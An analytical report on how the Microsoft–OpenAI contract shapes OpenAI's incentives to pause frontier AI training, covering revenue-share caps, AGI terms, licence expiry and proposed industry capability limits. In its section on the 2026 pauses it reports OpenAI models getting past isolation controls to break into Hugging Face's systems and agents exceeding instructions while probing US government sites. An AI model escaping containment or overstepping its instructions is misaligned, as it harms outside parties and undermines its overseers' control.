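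Courts sometimes read an unwritten duty of effort into a contract. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), a fashion designer gave a businessman the exclusive right to market her endorsements for half the profits. New York's highest court held that he had to make reasonable efforts, because otherwise she might have earned nothing. Microsoft could similarly argue that its share of OpenAI's revenue is worth little if OpenAI stops improving its products. But the designer depended entirely on the businessman's work, whereas Microsoft also has its cloud business, shares in OpenAI and a licence to OpenAI's models. A judge would also probably be very reluctant to order a company to train a more powerful AI system.

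### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026. It first did so in July, after its models broke into the systems of the AI startup Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, and they got past the controls meant to isolate them, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

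OpenAI halted training a second time on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Three days later, it confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described the delay as the company's latest effort to slow the technology's advance.

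There appears to be no report that Microsoft objected to either pause. If the contract had contained a strict schedule, the pauses would probably have caused a dispute, and it would probably have leaked, as the companies' earlier disputes did. The pauses are weaker evidence about a long halt, since OpenAI had a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by November.

The September pause also cost Microsoft little at first. ChatGPT and the API kept running (北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026), so Microsoft kept earning its share of OpenAI's sales. Most of the cost of a training pause comes months later, when the next model is late.

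### The reward for reaching AGI early

Until April 2026, OpenAI had a large financial incentive to reach AGI quickly and declare it promptly, because verification by the expert panel would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and some of Microsoft's rights.

The payments alone would have made a safety pause expensive. If OpenAI had $80 billion of revenue in 2028 and paid Microsoft the reported 20%, it would have owed about $1.3 billion a month until the panel verified AGI. A pause that delayed verification from January to July of that year would have cost OpenAI $8 billion in extra payments. The same pause in 2030, with revenue of $170 billion a year, would have cost $17 billion.

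Microsoft, by contrast, stood to lose money once the expert panel recognised one of OpenAI's models as AGI. It wanted the models to become more capable and more profitable, but a pause just short of AGI would have suited it. The panel also weakened OpenAI's reason to rush, because reaching AGI early would have gained it nothing under the contract unless the experts were convinced.

An older term made delay costly in a different way. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) also reported from the trial that Microsoft's $92 billion target return was to grow by 20% a year from 2025. If OpenAI had still owed the whole amount, a one-year delay would have added $18.4 billion before inflation and left less for the nonprofit. This pressure ended in October 2025, when the capped returns ended.

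Under the April amendment, reaching AGI a year sooner no longer saves OpenAI any payments. This is the amendment's most useful change for anyone who wants OpenAI to be free to slow down near AGI.

### Fixed dates and the incentive to wait

Fixed end dates can give OpenAI a reason to delay finishing some work until after they pass. The revenue share and any surviving research rights expire by the end of 2030, and Microsoft's licence to models and products expires two years later. The strength of the incentive depends on what Microsoft would keep after each date.

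The incentive to delay is strongest for research methods. If OpenAI discovered a much cheaper way to train models in November 2030, Microsoft's engineers might learn it within weeks and would still know it in January. OpenAI could keep the method to itself by waiting two months.

OpenAI would have less reason to postpone a finished model. If it completed one in October 2032, Microsoft's rights to it would, on the most natural reading, last less than three months. Microsoft could hardly build the model into a product in that time, and OpenAI would lose a quarter's sales by waiting until January. OpenAI would have more reason to wait if the contract let Microsoft keep using copies it already had after the licence ended.

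Delaying sales into 2031 would reduce OpenAI's revenue share payments only if the company is not going to reach the cap before the end of 2030. In that case, moving $5 billion of sales from December to January would save it $1 billion, although some of those customers might buy from a competitor in the meantime.

These terms do little to make OpenAI more careful. The deadlines reward it for keeping a discovery from Microsoft, which it can do without slowing its own research. OpenAI could also use the weeks before a deadline for safety testing, but the contract gives it no reason to choose testing over secrecy.

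### What a delay costs each company

Suppose that in 2027 OpenAI delays a model to do more safety testing and permanently loses $5 billion of sales. At the reported 20% revenue share, Microsoft would lose $1 billion and OpenAI would lose the other $4 billion, before costs.

That is the whole effect only if OpenAI's payments never reach the cap. The table applies the reported $38 billion cap to three invented forecasts of OpenAI's revenue from 2026 to 2030, with and without the loss.

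| Total revenue before the loss | Microsoft receives without the delay | Microsoft receives with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| $175bn | $35bn by the end of 2030 | $34bn by the end of 2030 |
| $450bn | $38bn by the end of March 2029 | $38bn by mid-April 2029 |
| $955bn | $38bn by about 20 June 2028 | $38bn by about 1 July 2028 |

In the middle forecast, Microsoft receives $1 billion less in 2027 but recovers it in the spring of 2029. At an interest rate of 10% a year, this delay costs Microsoft about $160 million, roughly a sixth of what it would lose without a cap.

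OpenAI then bears almost the whole loss. It earns $5 billion less but pays Microsoft the same total, so it loses $5 billion, before expenses, instead of $4 billion. The cap gives Microsoft less reason to object to a delay and OpenAI slightly more reason to avoid one.

If OpenAI would have spent $85 to earn each $100, the lost sales would have left it $750 million before paying Microsoft. Without a cap, it would have owed Microsoft $1 billion on those sales, so losing them would leave it $250 million better off. If its payments would reach the cap even without those sales, the delay costs it the full $750 million.

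Losing $5 billion in sales would have been severe for OpenAI in 2025, when it had $13 billion of revenue and lost $21 billion (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI's financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses*). In the middle forecast, that amount is a tenth of the company's 2027 revenue. But OpenAI pays for much of its work with investors' money, so a delay could hurt it more by discouraging investors than by reducing sales. Mawson relays a report that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wanted to stabilise the company's finances before a share offering because it had promised to buy so much computing power. OpenAI has also committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, which presses it to keep revenue growing because it must pay those bills even if it trains fewer models.

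### If OpenAI paused and Microsoft carried on

Microsoft's licence gives OpenAI a less direct reason not to pause. If OpenAI stops training because its next model might be dangerous, Microsoft may still have the weights of OpenAI's latest model and permission to build on them. Microsoft could train that model further and release something more capable, and OpenAI would have given up its lead without delaying the danger.

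The argument depends on Microsoft having a copy of the model that worried OpenAI, or one close to it. If Microsoft receives only released models, it would start from an older and presumably safer one.

Microsoft would also need enough computing power. It owns enormous data centres, but it rents much of their capacity to customers, including OpenAI. A pause would not automatically free OpenAI's share, since OpenAI would still be running ChatGPT and might keep paying for chips it was not using. Microsoft could take capacity from other customers, but this would cost it money.

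The objection that Microsoft lacks the staff to improve OpenAI's models is weaker than it used to be. Suleyman's team once had trouble replicating those models, but it can now train a near-frontier model from scratch, so it could probably improve one that OpenAI had already trained.

The compute thresholds would matter most in this case, because Microsoft would be using OpenAI's IP. However, they cover only work on AGI and may have lapsed. Microsoft might also lack some of OpenAI's methods. If its research rights survived, it could learn the methods OpenAI had developed before the pause. It might also learn any new safety techniques OpenAI developed during the pause, which would be good for everyone.

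Even if Microsoft had all it needed, a pause by OpenAI could still slow progress. If OpenAI stopped for six months and Microsoft, starting from the same model, worked at half OpenAI's usual speed, Microsoft would make only three months' worth of OpenAI's usual progress. The pause would delay progress by three months, but OpenAI would lose its lead.

The argument is weaker still if Anthropic and Google continue at full speed, because they will then advance the frontier whether or not Microsoft builds on OpenAI's work. Microsoft's licence matters most when the other leading labs have agreed to slow down and Microsoft has not.

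### Microsoft as a shareholder

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI probably gives it a stronger interest in OpenAI's pace than the revenue share does. OpenAI's February 2026 funding round valued the company at $840 billion, including the new money. If a long delay reduced that by 5%, a quarter of the company would be worth $10.5 billion less, whereas Microsoft's revenue-share loss in the example above is at most $1 billion.

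Microsoft also depends on OpenAI as a customer. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis of Microsoft's filings that traced about 70% of the company's AI revenue to OpenAI. A slowdown in OpenAI's growth would therefore reduce Microsoft's sales as well as the value of its investment.

But Microsoft's interest in faster growth doesn't give it the power to require it. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company, and Microsoft is a minority shareholder. Delaware law lets owners of at least 2% of a public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance shareholders' interests with the company's public purpose, and Microsoft owns far more than that. However, OpenAI promised California's attorney general that its directors would consider only its mission when deciding safety and security issues, so a suit against a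 genuine safety pause would probably fail. Microsoft would have a better case if OpenAI called a commercial decision a safety measure.

A share offering would bring in new owners with similar interests. Mawson reports that when OpenAI announced its confidential filing in June, it said it might wait to go public because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". OpenAI did not say which things, but slowing down could well be one, because a listed company has to explain each disappointing quarter to the market.

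### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but that superintelligence requires deliberate choices about what to build. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

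*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes limits that could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the same measure a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

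They did say that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that without shared rules cautious labs would fall behind. They described pressure from rival labs rather than a contract. That fits the published terms, although OpenAI would have had good reason not to blame one of its largest shareholders in public.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. It described safeguards at three stages: containing models during research, testing and monitoring them while staff use them, and preventing misuse after release. Extra containment can slow training, which delays the model for everyone. Extra testing after training delays the model's release in ChatGPT, but it delays Microsoft only if Microsoft has to wait for OpenAI's release or has agreed to wait for the tests.

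### Whether a limit on OpenAI would bind Microsoft

If OpenAI adopted a limit on its own, no published term would require Microsoft to follow it. OpenAI would have no model above the limit to license to Microsoft, but Microsoft could train its own models past the limit, and perhaps OpenAI's too.

An agreement among labs would bind Microsoft only if it signed. Altman and Brockman called for a commitment from "every frontier lab", which should now include Microsoft. Its MAI-Base-2 model is slightly behind OpenAI's newest models on OpenAI's text-prediction test, where lower scores are better. If the labs set the first limit at 0.8, OpenAI would already have passed it, and Microsoft could keep improving its models until they reached 0.8. A shared limit would therefore let Microsoft catch up, which should make signing attractive.

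A limit on perplexity could also leave a loophole for a company that adapts other companies' models. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, to make it much better at practical work without necessarily making it better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. Microsoft could take an OpenAI model just inside the limit, train it this way and get a far more capable agent with the same perplexity.

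OpenAI has proposed a rule that could fill this gap. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of detailed, evidence-based argument that other safety-critical industries use. But OpenAI calls such rigour an aspiration, and its guidelines don't bind Microsoft.

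Only a government could impose a limit on Microsoft against its will. In its policy paper on cyber defence, OpenAI wrote that pacing would need government action as well as cooperation among labs. For cybersecurity, it wanted rules covering companies that host or deploy models as well as those that develop them. A pacing law that broad would bind Microsoft whether it had trained a model itself or adapted one of OpenAI's, but a law covering only the original developer might not apply to Microsoft when it adapted OpenAI's models.

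The US government seemed unlikely to pass such a law soon. In September President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported. The remaining option is a contract term in which Microsoft promises not to train OpenAI's models past any limit OpenAI has accepted for itself. OpenAI would have to offer something in return, and neither company has announced such a term.

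### Microsoft's position on pacing

Microsoft supports slowing down in principle. On 13 September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown, Nadella wrote that AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it helps humanity and stays under human control, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. He backed "deliberate pacing" to allow time for safety work. He also backed "embedded evaluators", independent experts who would examine frontier models from inside the labs.

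*Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) links the statement to the draft code of conduct Microsoft published the next day. The code limits how Microsoft's models may behave but not how fast the company may train them.

The fullest account of Microsoft's reasoning, 虎嗅网's *2026年9月AI巨头呼吁为前沿AI发展减速 微软发布《Humanist AI Code of Conduct》* (2026), concludes that the company cares more about human control of AI than about slowing development itself. It also describes a commercial strategy, because banks and hospitals want permissions, audit logs and a stop mechanism before they let an AI agent work, and Microsoft hopes to sell those controls.

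Nadella also wanted countries, industries and universities to share in governing frontier AI, rather than leaving it to a few companies. Microsoft might therefore resist a limit that OpenAI and Anthropic had designed between them, even if it agreed with the aim. His September statement did not commit Microsoft to stop when OpenAI stops.

Microsoft does not appear to have replied publicly to the November proposal. The closest it has come is an essay by Nadella about the cost of AI, which Constantin (2026) covered on 6 December in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*. Nadella argued that AI is already capable enough for much office work and that companies should ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" before choosing a model. If most of Microsoft's customers can do without a more capable model, Microsoft has less to lose from slower progress in frontier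 models. Yet Microsoft has kept building more capable models of its own.
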